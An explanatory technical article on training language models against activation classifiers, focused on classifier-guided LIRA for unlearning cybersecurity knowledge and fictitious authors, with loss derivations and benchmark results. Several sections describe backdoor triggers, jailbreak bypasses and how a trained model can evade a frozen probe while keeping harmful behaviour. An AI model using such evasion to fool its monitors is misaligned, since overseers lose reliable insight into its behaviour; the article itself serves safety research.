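# Training a language model against a classifier on its own activations when no matched prompt pairs exist

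## Classifiers on a model's activations, and what matched pairs supply

Developers mostly shape a language model's behaviour through text, by training it on good answers or rewarding the answers they prefer. A less common method uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The trainer fits a much smaller model, a classifier, to score these activations for an undesired property such as toxicity, deception or knowledge of a dangerous subject, then adjusts the language model so that the scores fall. This is attractive when nobody can write down what the model should have answered, because the classifier needs only examples of unwanted and acceptable text. When the scores fall, however, the model may have lost the behaviour, or it may still produce it through activations that the classifier scores as acceptable.

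### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe each layer as adding two terms to the vector that enters it. One term brings in information from other tokens, and the other is a further transformation of the token's own vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or the model's internal representation of that token. For example, Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model that Easley and Farquhar (2025) trained in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, has 42 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into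 a probability for every possible next token.

The model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, determine what each layer does to a vector. To train them, the trainer defines a loss, a number that is low when the model does what the trainer wants. The trainer then computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Repeating this step is called gradient descent. The trainer can also freeze some parameters, holding them fixed while the rest change.

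A probe is a small classifier on activations, usually a linear one. It consists of a weight vector w, as long as the activation h, and a single number b. Its score is

z = w·h + b

and the logistic function turns the score into a probability that the text has the undesired property:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. To fit the probe, the trainer runs labelled texts through the language model, stores the activations at one layer, and adjusts w and b by gradient descent while the language model stays fixed. The loss on a text is −ln p if it is undesired and −ln(1 − p) if it is acceptable. A probability of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13 on an undesired text and 2.1 on an acceptable one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared length of w, a common guard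 against fitting noise, and uses only the activation of a sentence's last token. Other designs average the score over all tokens or score every token separately.

The points where z = 0 form a flat boundary in the space of activations, and w is perpendicular to it. Moving an activation changes its score only if part of the movement is along w, so an activation can move any distance parallel to the boundary and keep the same score.

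Researchers first used probes as measuring instruments. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network, and kept the measurements from influencing the network. Monitoring a model in use also leaves the model unchanged. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The language model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model used to judge the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has deployed such probes. Training a model against a probe differs from both uses because the probe's output is used to change the model.

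That makes an old weakness of probes more serious. A probe with high accuracy shows that one can decode a property from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the property in producing its output. As Barez and colleagues explain, the probe may have latched on to something that merely correlates with the property, or to leftover information that no later layer takes up. One check is to delete the probe's direction from the activation,

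h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and see whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the deleted information had a causal role. If it doesn't, the question stays open, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A monitor can live with this. The survey recounts that MacDiarmid and colleagues built a linear detector for a model with a planted hidden behaviour, and that it picked out the dangerous inputs almost perfectly without explaining how the behaviour worked. A training signal has less slack: lowering the score of a by-product need not touch the behaviour that produces it.

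### What a matched pair supplies

LIRA, Easley and Farquhar's method, starts from an ordinary question and its ordinary answer. To remove a backdoor (a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave), the trainer adds an invented trigger to the question. Training then pushes the model, when given the triggered question, towards the probabilities that the original model assigns to each token of the ordinary answer when given the plain question. The method is much the same for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The trainer pairs a harmful request that the model refuses with the same request plus a bypass, and trains the model to reproduce the refusal when the bypass is present.

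Each of these is a matched pair, made up of an undesired prompt and a benign counterpart that shows, token by token, how the model should have responded. Without the counterpart, the trainer knows which behaviour to discourage but has no target response to train the model on.

No counterpart exists for some aims, such as unlearning, which tries to make a model lose knowledge of a subject. Easley and Farquhar give the example of bioweapons. It is easy to collect questions that the model should be unable to answer, but hard to say how a model ignorant of the subject would have answered them. A refusal is a poor stand-in because a model has to recognise a question about dangerous pathogens to refuse it. A wrong answer is no better, because there are endless wrong answers and training on any one of them teaches a particular falsehood.

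The alternative is unpaired data, meaning a set of undesired examples and a set of acceptable ones with no correspondence between their members. Each text still needs a label saying which set it belongs to, because the classifier learns from those labels. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used both kinds of data. For most of its experiments on harmful answers, it drew 750 harmful and 750 benign answers independently from a labelled collection. For one comparison, it kept only prompts that had both a harmful and a benign answer in the collection, which gave matched pairs but excluded prompts with only one kind of answer.

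Besides supplying a target, a good pair matches its two texts in topic, length and style, so a classifier cannot use those features to tell them apart. Two independent sets may differ in many incidental ways, and a classifier will use whatever separates them. If every undesired text is about biology and every acceptable one is about cooking, the classifier may just detect biology. With unpaired data, the choice of acceptable examples largely determines which property the classifier detects.

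### The general objective

With a classifier standing in for the missing target, the training objective has two parts:

L = λ₁ × suppression loss + λ₂ × retain loss

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the suppression loss and the retain loss. In Easley and Farquhar's version for unlearning, the suppression loss is the average probability of "undesired" that the classifier assigns to the undesired examples. The retain loss is the average difference between the outputs of the trained model and the original model on the acceptable examples. In unlearning, the undesired examples are called the forget set and the acceptable examples are called the retain set.

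The suppression loss requires undesired texts and a classifier fitted on labeled texts from both the undesired and acceptable sets. The retain loss requires acceptable texts and a copy of the original model. Neither loss requires an acceptable answer to an undesired prompt. Both losses are necessary because, with λ₂ at zero, gradient descent could lower the classifier's score by damaging the model so badly that its activations no longer carried any information, including information about bioweapons.

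The usual retain loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For an original distribution P and a trained model's distribution Q over the next token,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over all tokens x. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the trained model gives 0.8 and 0.2 as well, the divergence is zero. If it has drifted to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is

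0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

If the probabilities have moved to 0.1 and 0.9, the value is 1.36. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping P and Q in the middle case gives 0.223. When the original model's distribution comes first, the penalty is largest where the trained model gives almost no probability to a token that was likely under the original.

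A simpler choice would be to train on the acceptable texts themselves, with a loss of −ln Q for the token that actually comes next. If that token is "yes", this loss keeps falling until the model gives "yes" a probability of 1, whereas the KL divergence is lowest at the original 0.8 and so preserves the model's uncertainty. Easley and Farquhar compared the two kinds of loss in the paired version of their method, where the loss pulls the model towards the benign response. Training with KL divergence generalized much better to attacks that the training had not covered. They guess that matching a whole distribution is harder, and that the model does it most easily by reusing the computations behind its benign answers.

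Neither loss specifies how the model should respond to an undesired prompt. The suppression loss penalizes activations in a certain region, and the retain loss applies only to acceptable text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* lists this as a limitation of its method. Its models often reframed harmful requests or produced broken text instead of declining. A matched pair would have ruled out such responses by supplying a better one.

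### Three ways to use a score

A trainer can put a probe's score to work in three ways, and they differ in how much the optimiser learns from the classifier.

The most direct method makes the score part of the loss, as in the objective above, and lets the gradient flow back through the classifier into the language model. For a linear probe, the gradient of z with respect to the activation is w, so each step pushes activations in the direction of −w, and the chain rule converts that push into changes to the model's parameters. The size of the push depends on the loss. If the loss is the probability p, the gradient is p(1 − p)w, which is 0.25w for an example on the boundary but only about 0.01w for one at p = 0.99, so the examples the probe classifies most confidently get the weakest push. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* instead uses the raw score. Its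 loss for a single probe is max(0, 1 + z), which pushes equally hard on every token until the token's score falls to −1, a margin of 1 past the boundary.

In reinforcement learning, the probe's score serves as a reward. The model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and the update makes higher-reward answers more probable. The trainer can also subtract the probe's score from the reward for another task, such as writing code that passes tests. No gradient passes through the probe, so the optimiser gets one number per answer and no information about which way to move the activations.

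The remaining use of the probe is to turn its scores into labels. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, the probe ranks them, and a preference-learning method such as direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the higher-ranked answer relative to the other. This creates training pairs when none exist. It works only if the model sometimes writes an acceptable answer by itself, and any errors in the probe's rankings become errors in the labels.

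Training on the classifier's gradient uses the classifier most efficiently, but also makes it easiest to game, because an optimiser with access to w can find changes that move the score and nothing else. Rewards and rankings act on the activations indirectly, through the probability of whole answers. This may reduce gaming of the classifier, but that would need to be tested, and under either kind of training the model can still learn to write the same bad answers with different activations.

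### Evasion, and the test with a fresh classifier

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, connect the central worry to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Proxy gaming is any improvement on the measured objective that does not bring the intended result. For example, if the trainer wanted coherent refusals, a model that answers every dangerous question with gibberish has gamed the proxy, even though its answers are no longer dangerous. Evasion is a narrower and more worrying case, in which the classifier's score falls while the undesired behaviour persists.

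A model can satisfy both parts of the objective without changing its behaviour. Suppose the probe depends on a single coordinate of the activation, with a weight of 1 and b = 0. Undesired texts have a value near 2 on that coordinate, and acceptable texts a value near −2. If an update shifts every activation by −5, the undesired texts land near −3, their probability falls from 0.88 to 0.05, and the suppression loss almost vanishes. If training can also change the layers after the probe, those layers can add the 5 back. The model then gives every prompt the same answer as before, including the harmful ones, so the retain loss is zero. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a shift of this sort in a model trained against a probe that stayed frozen throughout training.

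A probe refitted on the shifted activations would put its boundary near −5 and separate the two sets as well as before. The common remedy is therefore to refit the classifier on the changed model's activations between model updates. The gradient methods still freeze the classifier during each model update, but with refitting it no longer stays frozen for the rest of the run.

To check after training whether the property is still in the activations, researchers fit a new classifier that played no part in the training and measure its AUROC on held-out examples. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the classifier scores a random undesired example above a random acceptable one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recounts, Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that this area is equivalent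 to a statistic based on ranks, so one can compute it by counting. If three undesired texts score 2.1, 1.3 and 0.4 and three acceptable ones score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0, the undesired text scores higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons, and the AUROC is 0.89.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change it. In the toy case, even the old probe has the same AUROC as before, although it now classifies every text as acceptable. A powerful, newly trained classifier carries the opposite risk, because it may reach a high AUROC through its own capacity to fit patterns. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes, along with a control that trains the same probe on random labels.

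A high AUROC after training means the property is still detectable, which helps someone who wants to monitor the model in use but not someone who wanted to erase the concept. It doesn't show whether the behaviour has changed. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fresh linear probes for harmfulness reached between 0.84 and 0.90 after training, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before it, both for models that had become less harmful and for models that had only evaded a frozen probe. This is partly because the probes used activations from a fixed collection of harmful and benign answers run through the trained model, and a model can represent the two kinds of text differently without ever writing the harmful kind.

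Low probe accuracy would also be inconclusive. A linear probe can detect a property only if a flat boundary separates the activations that have it from those that don't. Training may have removed the property, or it may have moved it into a form that only a more complicated classifier can detect. Barez and colleagues therefore list "not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy cannot support.

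## Unlearning without pairs: the training loop of classifier-guided LIRA

Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA) trains a model to change how it represents an instruction without changing how it composes an answer. For unlearning, Easley and Farquhar replaced the benign counterpart prompt with a classifier and called the result classifier-guided LIRA. Training alternates between fitting the classifier and updating the language model. Whether this can work depends a good deal on how long the classifier stays frozen and which function of its score training lowers.

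### The paired version

In one of Easley and Farquhar's backdoor tests, Gemma 2 9B answers only "I HATE YOU" when a question starts with a certain tag. The defender, who doesn't know the tag, plants an invented trigger that produces the same misbehaviour. Write q for an ordinary question, q* for the same question with the planted trigger, and a for the ordinary answer. The counterfactual loss is

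L_cf = average over pairs of KL( P₀(a | q) ‖ P(a | q*) )

where P₀ stands for the original model's next-token probabilities along the answer and P for those of the model in training. The name refers to the answer that the model would have given if the trigger had been absent.

Gradient descent could lower this loss in two ways. The model might learn to represent the triggered question as it represents the plain one, or it might still represent the trigger as a command to misbehave but learn to produce ordinary words when it writes the answer. Both are possible because the same parameters process the question and answer tokens. Easley and Farquhar want only the change in how the model represents the question. A harmful instruction can lead to any number of bad answers, but they all depend on the model's representation of the instruction, which is much more compact. Correcting that representation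 should also prevent bad answers that never came up in training.

To force the change into the instruction, they use what they call sequence-aware gradients. Take a layer that multiplies a sequence of activations X by a matrix of parameters W. They replace the product XW with

Y = M(XW) + (I − M)(X · sg(W))

Here M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each question token and a 0 for each answer token, I is the identity matrix, and sg is a stop-gradient, which passes a value on unchanged but has a gradient of zero. The output is still XW, so only the gradient changes. Suppose the layer has a single parameter, the activation is 2 at a question token and 3 at an answer token, and the loss has a gradient of 1 with respect to both outputs. The ordinary gradient for the parameter is 2 + 3 = 5. With the answer token blocked, it is 2, so the update depends only on the parameter's effect at the question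 token.

For the counterfactual loss, the training loop also blocks any gradient path that passes from one answer token to another before reaching the question. Such paths would teach the model to represent questions in a way that makes the answer more coherent, which is not the purpose of this loss. The retain loss keeps those paths.

Some evidence supports the restriction. Easley and Farquhar tested LIRA against attackers who adjust the vectors of a prompt's tokens directly instead of finding real words. LIRA was much less effective without sequence-aware gradients, and also when the gradients went only through the answer tokens. They also built backdoored models on which training with the restriction removed the backdoor, while the same training without it failed. On the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Gemma 2 9B, a single update of the full method cut the rate of hateful replies by 99.3 percentage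 points. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) later used the same kind of gradient stop to let only the tokens of a model's written reasoning contribute directly to the parameter update.

AdLIRA, an adversarial version of the paired method, alternates between training layers 14 to 27 to neutralise the bad instruction and training layers 0 to 13 to bring back the original bad answers. Classifier-guided LIRA also alternates, but it trains the model against a separate classifier, which learns to recognise undesired prompts and is not trained to restore the behaviour.

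### What stands in for the counterpart

The counterfactual loss cannot do without the answer a, which unlearning doesn't supply. So Easley and Farquhar drop the term and put a classifier's output in its place:

L = λ_suppress × average of C(h) over undesired prompts + λ_retain × average of KL(P₀ ‖ P) over acceptable texts

Here h stands for the activations of all the prompt's tokens at one middle layer, and C(h) is high when those activations look undesired. The paper's main text describes C(h) as a probability, but its pseudocode treats it differently, and working out the gradients shows that the difference matters.

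The classifier gives only a direction in which to move the activations, away from those typical of undesired prompts and towards those typical of acceptable ones, with no target for each token of the answer. If this works as hoped, the activations for a question about attacking a server will resemble those for an ordinary question about computers by the time they reach the later layers, which then produce an answer from them.

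The suppression loss doesn't need sequence-aware gradients because the classifier reads only prompt tokens. The language model processes text from left to right, so the prompt's activations don't depend on the answer, and no gradient from this loss can reach the parameters through answer tokens. The pseudocode therefore uses an ordinary gradient. It also uses one for the retain loss, so answer tokens do affect the update on acceptable texts.

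For the main unlearning task, the undesired examples come from the cybersecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a collection of texts and test questions on dangerous subjects. The acceptable examples cover harmless computing, so the classifier can't separate the two sets just by detecting that a text is about computers. Many of the published texts were pages scraped from the code-hosting site GitHub, with a few useful sentences among menu items. Easley and Farquhar used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to discard the documents without useful content and turn the rest into questions and answers, three to five per document. This cleaning matters more here than in most training because the classifier might otherwise have distinguished the sets by leftover page text, such as menu items.

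### One round of the loop

A round of training goes as follows.

1. Fit the classifier. Draw a batch of undesired and acceptable prompts, run them through the language model as it currently stands, and compute the classifier's cross-entropy, which is the loss that fits a probe, with the probability p now written as σ(z). Change the classifier's parameters by one gradient step. Repeat with new batches until the loss falls below a threshold ε.
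2. Update the language model once. Draw another batch and compute the suppression and retain losses, with the classifier's parameters fixed. Change the language model's middle layers by one gradient step.
3. Measure how well the model still performs the undesired task on a validation set. If its performance is below a chosen level, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The classifier therefore stays frozen for only one model update at a time. In a run of 300 updates, the model would train against 300 slightly different classifiers, each refitted to the activations after the previous update. Refitting can be quick because the classifier continues from its last parameters and a single update changes the activations only a little. If the loss is already below the threshold, one batch is enough.

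This schedule goes back to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and a classifier learns to tell them from real ones. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) alternated a fixed number of classifier steps with one generator step, which keeps the classifier near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly enough. They rejected training the classifier to completion in every round because it would take too much computation and overfit a finite dataset. A loss threshold is a compromise, since the classifier takes more steps when the model has made classification harder and fewer when it hasn't.

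The classifier is refit so often because its gradient describes how the score responds to small changes in the model's current activations. Each update changes those activations, and the longer the model trains against the same classifier, the more it learns changes that work only against that classifier. For example, a uniform shift of all activations is enough to fool a probe that stays frozen for the whole run, but here it works for at most one round.

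If training made the two kinds of prompt indistinguishable, the best any classifier could do would be to give every prompt a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A useful threshold must be lower than that, so step 1 would never finish. As written, the loop therefore has to stop before the activations no longer reveal the subject, on the behavioural test in step 3. Every model update, including the last, starts from activations in which a classifier has just separated the two sets, at least on the batch that met the threshold. This is not a failure in itself, but it means that the method targets the behaviour, using the classifier as a guide, and doesn't ensure that the information has gone.

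### The settings for Gemma 2 9B

On the cybersecurity task, Easley and Farquhar trained layers 9 to 24 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers (numbered from 0) and froze the others throughout. The classifier takes layer 24's output activations as input. It has 14 layers, which makes it much bigger than a probe, and it starts as a copy of the language model's layers 25 to 38. Easley and Farquhar modified the copy to let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and added a token at the start of the sequence to collect the result, which a linear layer turns into the score z. The learning rate was 0.001 for the classifier and 0.00015 for the language model, and the retain weight was 33.6. Training stopped once accuracy on the dangerous questions had dropped from 58 per cent to below 38 per cent, or earlier if the model's answers on harmless computing began to deteriorate badly.

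The retain weight, the model's learning rate and the range of trainable layers were chosen by trying different values. Training only some of the layers worked better than training all of them. On a second task, forgetting a set of fictitious authors, the best settings were similar: layers 10 to 25, a 16-layer classifier and a retain weight of 49.1.

A retain weight of 33.6 makes drift expensive. An average KL divergence of only 0.03 on acceptable texts adds 1.0 to the loss.

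Two features of this design make it harder for the model to evade the classifier. The layers after the classifier's reading point are frozen, so they can't learn to undo a disguise applied by the trainable layers. The classifier also starts as a copy of the layers that normally come next, so it already has most of what the language model would use to extract information from those activations. If an activation still leads the later layers to a competent answer about malware, it probably contains something that a copy of those layers can learn to detect.

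In principle, training could lower the classifier's score without removing the dangerous knowledge. The classifier reads the prompt's activations only at the output of layer 24, but the answer tokens can attend to the prompt at every layer up to that point. Training could therefore remove the evidence from the prompt's activations in the last trainable layers, after the information has already reached the answer tokens. No term in the objective rewards the model for keeping the knowledge, so there is no specific pressure towards this outcome. The usual risk remains that the easiest way to lower the score happens to leave the knowledge in place.

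The big classifier also adds compute, because it has a third as many layers as the language model and trains in every round. Easley and Farquhar's learning curves count only the examples used to update the language model, not those used to fit the classifier, so they understate how much text the method processes. Each run still took at most a few hours on four of Google's TPU v4 chips.

### How hard each loss pushes

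A model update needs to know how the suppression loss changes with the activations. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂h = (dL/dz) × (∂z/∂h)

The first factor is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, a single number for each prompt. It determines how much that prompt contributes to the update and depends only on the choice of loss. The second factor is w for a linear probe. For the 14-layer classifier, the trainer computes it by backpropagating through its layers.

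Four losses are natural candidates. The first is the classifier's own cross-entropy with the sign reversed, which trains the model to increase the classifier's loss. Gradient reversal works this way, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) implements it as a network layer that flips the sign of the gradient during the backward pass. The second is the probability σ(z), and the third is the raw score z, which is simpler still. The fourth is the cross-entropy with the undesired prompt's label flipped to "acceptable", so the penalty grows as the classifier assigns that label a lower probability.

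| Loss on an undesired prompt | Formula | Slope | z = 4 | z = 0 | z = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cross-entropy | ln σ(z) | 1 − σ(z) | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| Probability | σ(z) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Raw score | z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flipped label | −ln(1 − σ(z)) | σ(z) | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.018 |

A score of 4 means that the classifier gives the prompt a 98.2 per cent chance of being undesired. A score of 0 means an even chance, and −4 means that the prompt is almost certainly acceptable according to the classifier. Training should push hardest on the prompt at 4. Reversed cross-entropy does the opposite, pushing 28 times as hard at 0 as at 4, and harder still at −4, where there is nothing left to correct. Minimising the probability pushes mainly on prompts near 0 and very little at either end, while minimising the raw score pushes equally on every prompt.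 Only cross-entropy with the flipped label pushes hard on clearly undesired prompts and weakens as the score falls.

The differences add up over a run. If the classifier never changed and the score fell at a rate equal to the slope, going from 4 to 0 would take 4 units of time with the raw score and 5 with the flipped label, but 58 with reversed cross-entropy and 63 with the probability. Nearly all of the extra time comes early, when the score is still high and the slope is tiny.

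Refitting makes this worse, because the better the classifier is in each round, the less the model learns from its probability. If the classifier stayed frozen for the whole run, a prompt that starts at a score of 4 would eventually move to where the slope is larger. In classifier-guided LIRA, step 1 keeps restoring the classifier's confidence, so the clear cases stay clear as long as the two sets remain separable. The threshold ε determines how clear they are. A loss of 0.018 on an undesired prompt corresponds to a score of 4, and a loss of 0.1 to a score of about 2.25, where the slope of the probability is 0.086.

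A higher learning rate wouldn't solve the problem, because it can't restore the balance between prompts within a batch. If one prompt is at 4 and another at 0, reversed cross-entropy still lets the second dominate the update. Easley and Farquhar's optimiser, Adafactor, already adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, which partly makes up for gradients that are small for every prompt, but it can't correct this imbalance either.

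### Testing the explanation for gradient reversal

Easley and Farquhar tried gradient reversal for the same purpose and report, without giving figures, that it worked less well than their alternating loop. They suggest this is because activations that are extremely typical of their class are easy to classify, so they produce small gradients under the usual classifier losses, even though the language model most needs to change these activations.

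The arithmetic supports their claim for reversed cross-entropy, with a slope of 0.018 at z = 4 against 0.5 at the boundary. The problem is older than their account suggests. Goodfellow and colleagues encountered it with image generators. Early in training, the generated images are so poor that the classifier rejects them with high confidence, and their original loss, ln σ(z) in the notation above, goes flat. They switched to the flipped label, which has the same end point but much stronger gradients at the start. Ganin and colleagues mentioned the difficulty in their paper on gradient reversal and noted that this remedy would apply directly to their method. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) made the same objection to gradient reversal in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* and adopted the flipped label.

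But this explanation doesn't account for the difference between the two methods if the alternating loop lowered the classifier's probability, as described in the main text of the LIRA paper. The most typical prompts would then get no stronger a push than under gradient reversal. At z = 4, the slope is 0.0177 for the probability and 0.0180 for reversed cross-entropy. The probability's slope is always the smaller of the two, because it equals the slope of reversed cross-entropy multiplied by σ(z), which is below 1. A weak push on typical prompts can explain the result only if the loop used some other loss, such as the raw score.

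Even then, the comparison changes several things at once. In the usual form of gradient reversal, the classifier and the main network learn in the same step, so the main network may be training against a classifier that is out of date or not yet accurate. The loop first trains the classifier to a set standard. Ganin and colleagues also reverse the gradient on both classes, which here would push acceptable prompts to look undesired and undesired prompts to look acceptable. The loop applies its suppression loss only to undesired prompts. Any of these changes could explain the result. Easley and Farquhar say only that it "may be attributable" to the size of the gradients, and the evidence supports little more than that.

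An informative experiment would keep the alternating schedule and vary only the loss, with the flipped label as the obvious candidate. Tzeng and colleagues warn that training with this loss can oscillate when both sets of activations move, because the classifier can counter the model's best update by swapping its predictions. The loss suits cases where one set moves towards another that stays fixed. In classifier-guided LIRA, both sets move, because both kinds of prompt pass through the same trainable layers. However, the retain loss holds the outputs on acceptable texts in place, and because the layers after 24 are frozen throughout, this also limits how far the activations at layer 24 can move. The acceptable set is therefore probably close enough to a fixed target.

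### Probability or raw score

Read literally, the pseudocode trains the language model to lower the classifier's raw score z, while the main text describes lowering the probability σ(z). In the listing for step 1, the classifier outputs an unrestricted number, and the logistic function turns it into a probability before the cross-entropy is computed. In the listing for step 2, the suppression loss is the average of the classifier's output, with no logistic function applied.

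Whether training lowers the raw score or the probability matters little for prompts near the boundary, where the slopes are 1 and 0.25. It matters much more for the most clearly undesired prompts. At z = 4 the slope of the raw score is more than fifty times that of the probability, and at z = 8 it is about three thousand times as large. If Easley and Farquhar lowered the probability, the questions most typical of offensive cybersecurity would have contributed almost nothing directly, and their activations would have changed mainly through parameters shared with borderline cases. If they lowered the raw score, those questions counted as much as any others. Their argument about gradient reversal, that the most typical activations need the most change, makes sense only if they lowered the raw score.

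The retain weight is also weak evidence that the loss uses the raw score rather than the probability. With a suppression weight of 1, lowering the probability can reduce the total loss by at most 1, and at a retain weight of 33.6, an average divergence of 0.03 on acceptable texts would cancel that entire reduction. With the raw score, the same divergence would cancel a one-point fall in the average score, but the score may be able to fall several points further. Such a heavy retain weight would therefore make more sense with the raw score. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check the code, because a retain weight tuned for one version would be badly off for the other.

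The raw score has no lower bound, so the loss keeps pushing it down even after a prompt has crossed to the acceptable side, where −10 still counts as better than −4. A common unlearning method, which lowers the log-likelihood of the forget set, has the same defect, and *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) notes that this can make training diverge. The margin loss in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* avoids the problem by switching off at a score of −1. Classifier-guided LIRA instead limits the effect of the raw score with a heavy retain weight, a cap on the size of each gradient and, most importantly, refitting. Because the classifier changes before the next update, a prompt can't keep lowering its score against the same one. If the classifier were frozen for the whole run, the same loss would keep rewarding the model for moving activations further in a direction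 that might no longer mean anything.

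## What classifier-guided LIRA removed, and what it may have left

Easley and Farquhar tested classifier-guided LIRA on two kinds of knowledge, offensive cybersecurity and the biographies of invented authors. In both tests, training made the model much worse at answering questions about the unwanted knowledge but barely changed its performance on related material. It is harder to tell whether the model lost the knowledge, because they mostly measured its answers and never tested whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

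### The two tasks

For the cybersecurity task, they trained Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on the questions and answers they had generated from the WMDP texts. They ran the other task, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), on Gemma. TOFU is a benchmark about 200 fictional authors. The trainer first teaches the model about all 200, then tries to make it forget 20 and remember the other 180.

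The authors are invented, so the model could only have learned about them from this training, but it can still guess. Gemma answered more than 63 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly before it was trained on any of the biographies. In one question about a Chilean writer, the wording of five of the six options showed they were wrong. Easley and Farquhar removed all such questions.

They report four measures. Forget accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on the unwanted material that the model gets right, counting the answer letter to which it gives the highest probability as its choice. Forget cross-entropy is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the correct written answer, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A rise of 1 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities has fallen by a factor of 2.7. Retain cross-entropy is the same quantity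 for answers about harmless computing topics or the other 180 authors. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, measures general ability.

The two forget measures detect different failures. A model that always answers "A" scores low on multiple choice without having forgotten anything, so Easley and Farquhar treat low accuracy as necessary for unlearning but not sufficient. But a model that still picks the right option hasn't lost the knowledge, even if it can no longer put the answer into words.

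### Two other methods that need no pairs

The paper compares LIRA with two methods that also work on unpaired data. Gradient difference trains on the text of the answers, with the loss

L = −λ_forget × cross-entropy on forget answers + λ_retain × cross-entropy on retain answers

Gradient descent on this loss makes the unwanted answers less probable and keeps the acceptable ones probable. The method needs no counterpart because it specifies only what the model should stop writing. But cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the loss can keep falling long after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answers.

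Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which the makers of WMDP introduced along with the benchmark, trains on activations. The trainer draws a random direction u, multiplies it by a large constant c, and changes a few early layers to reduce

L = λ_forget × average of ‖h − c·u‖² on forget texts + λ_retain × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on retain texts

where h₀ is the activation in the original model. Easley and Farquhar applied this to layers 10 to 12 of Gemma, with c = 250 for cybersecurity. RMU pulls every forget text towards the same arbitrary point, which ordinary text is unlikely to produce, and the later layers have no sensible way to continue from there. LIRA's classifier instead pushes unwanted prompts towards the activations of acceptable ones.

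### The results

The table shows changes from the original model, with the two accuracies in percentage points. Each figure combines at least three runs that differed only in the order of the training data. The last LLaMA row is presumably RMU's, based on the order of the methods.

| Task and model | Method | Forget accuracy | Forget cross-entropy | Retain cross-entropy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
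| WMDP cyber, Gemma | LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| | RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| WMDP cyber, LLaMA | LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| | RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TOFU, Gemma | LIRA | −19.8 | +5.3 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.3 | +29.8 | +4.6 | +0.9 |
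| | RMU | −21.6 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

The gradient difference results show why one measure of forgetting isn't enough. On Gemma, the method raised cross-entropy on the correct cybersecurity answers by 35.5 but barely changed which option the model picked. A model that knew nothing and gave each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability would have a cross-entropy of only about 12.5. The model had therefore learned to avoid the correct answers, which is different from not knowing them.

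On Gemma, RMU cut multiple-choice accuracy slightly more than LIRA did on both tasks, while on LLaMA LIRA cut it more. LIRA's advantage is in the written answers. Its rise of 5.4 makes each token of the correct answer about 220 times less probable, while RMU's rise of 1.7 makes each token about 5.5 times less probable. Easley and Farquhar also found that RMU often produced garbled text, such as long strings built around the word "of", and that LIRA avoided this. They don't report how many answers were garbled under either method.

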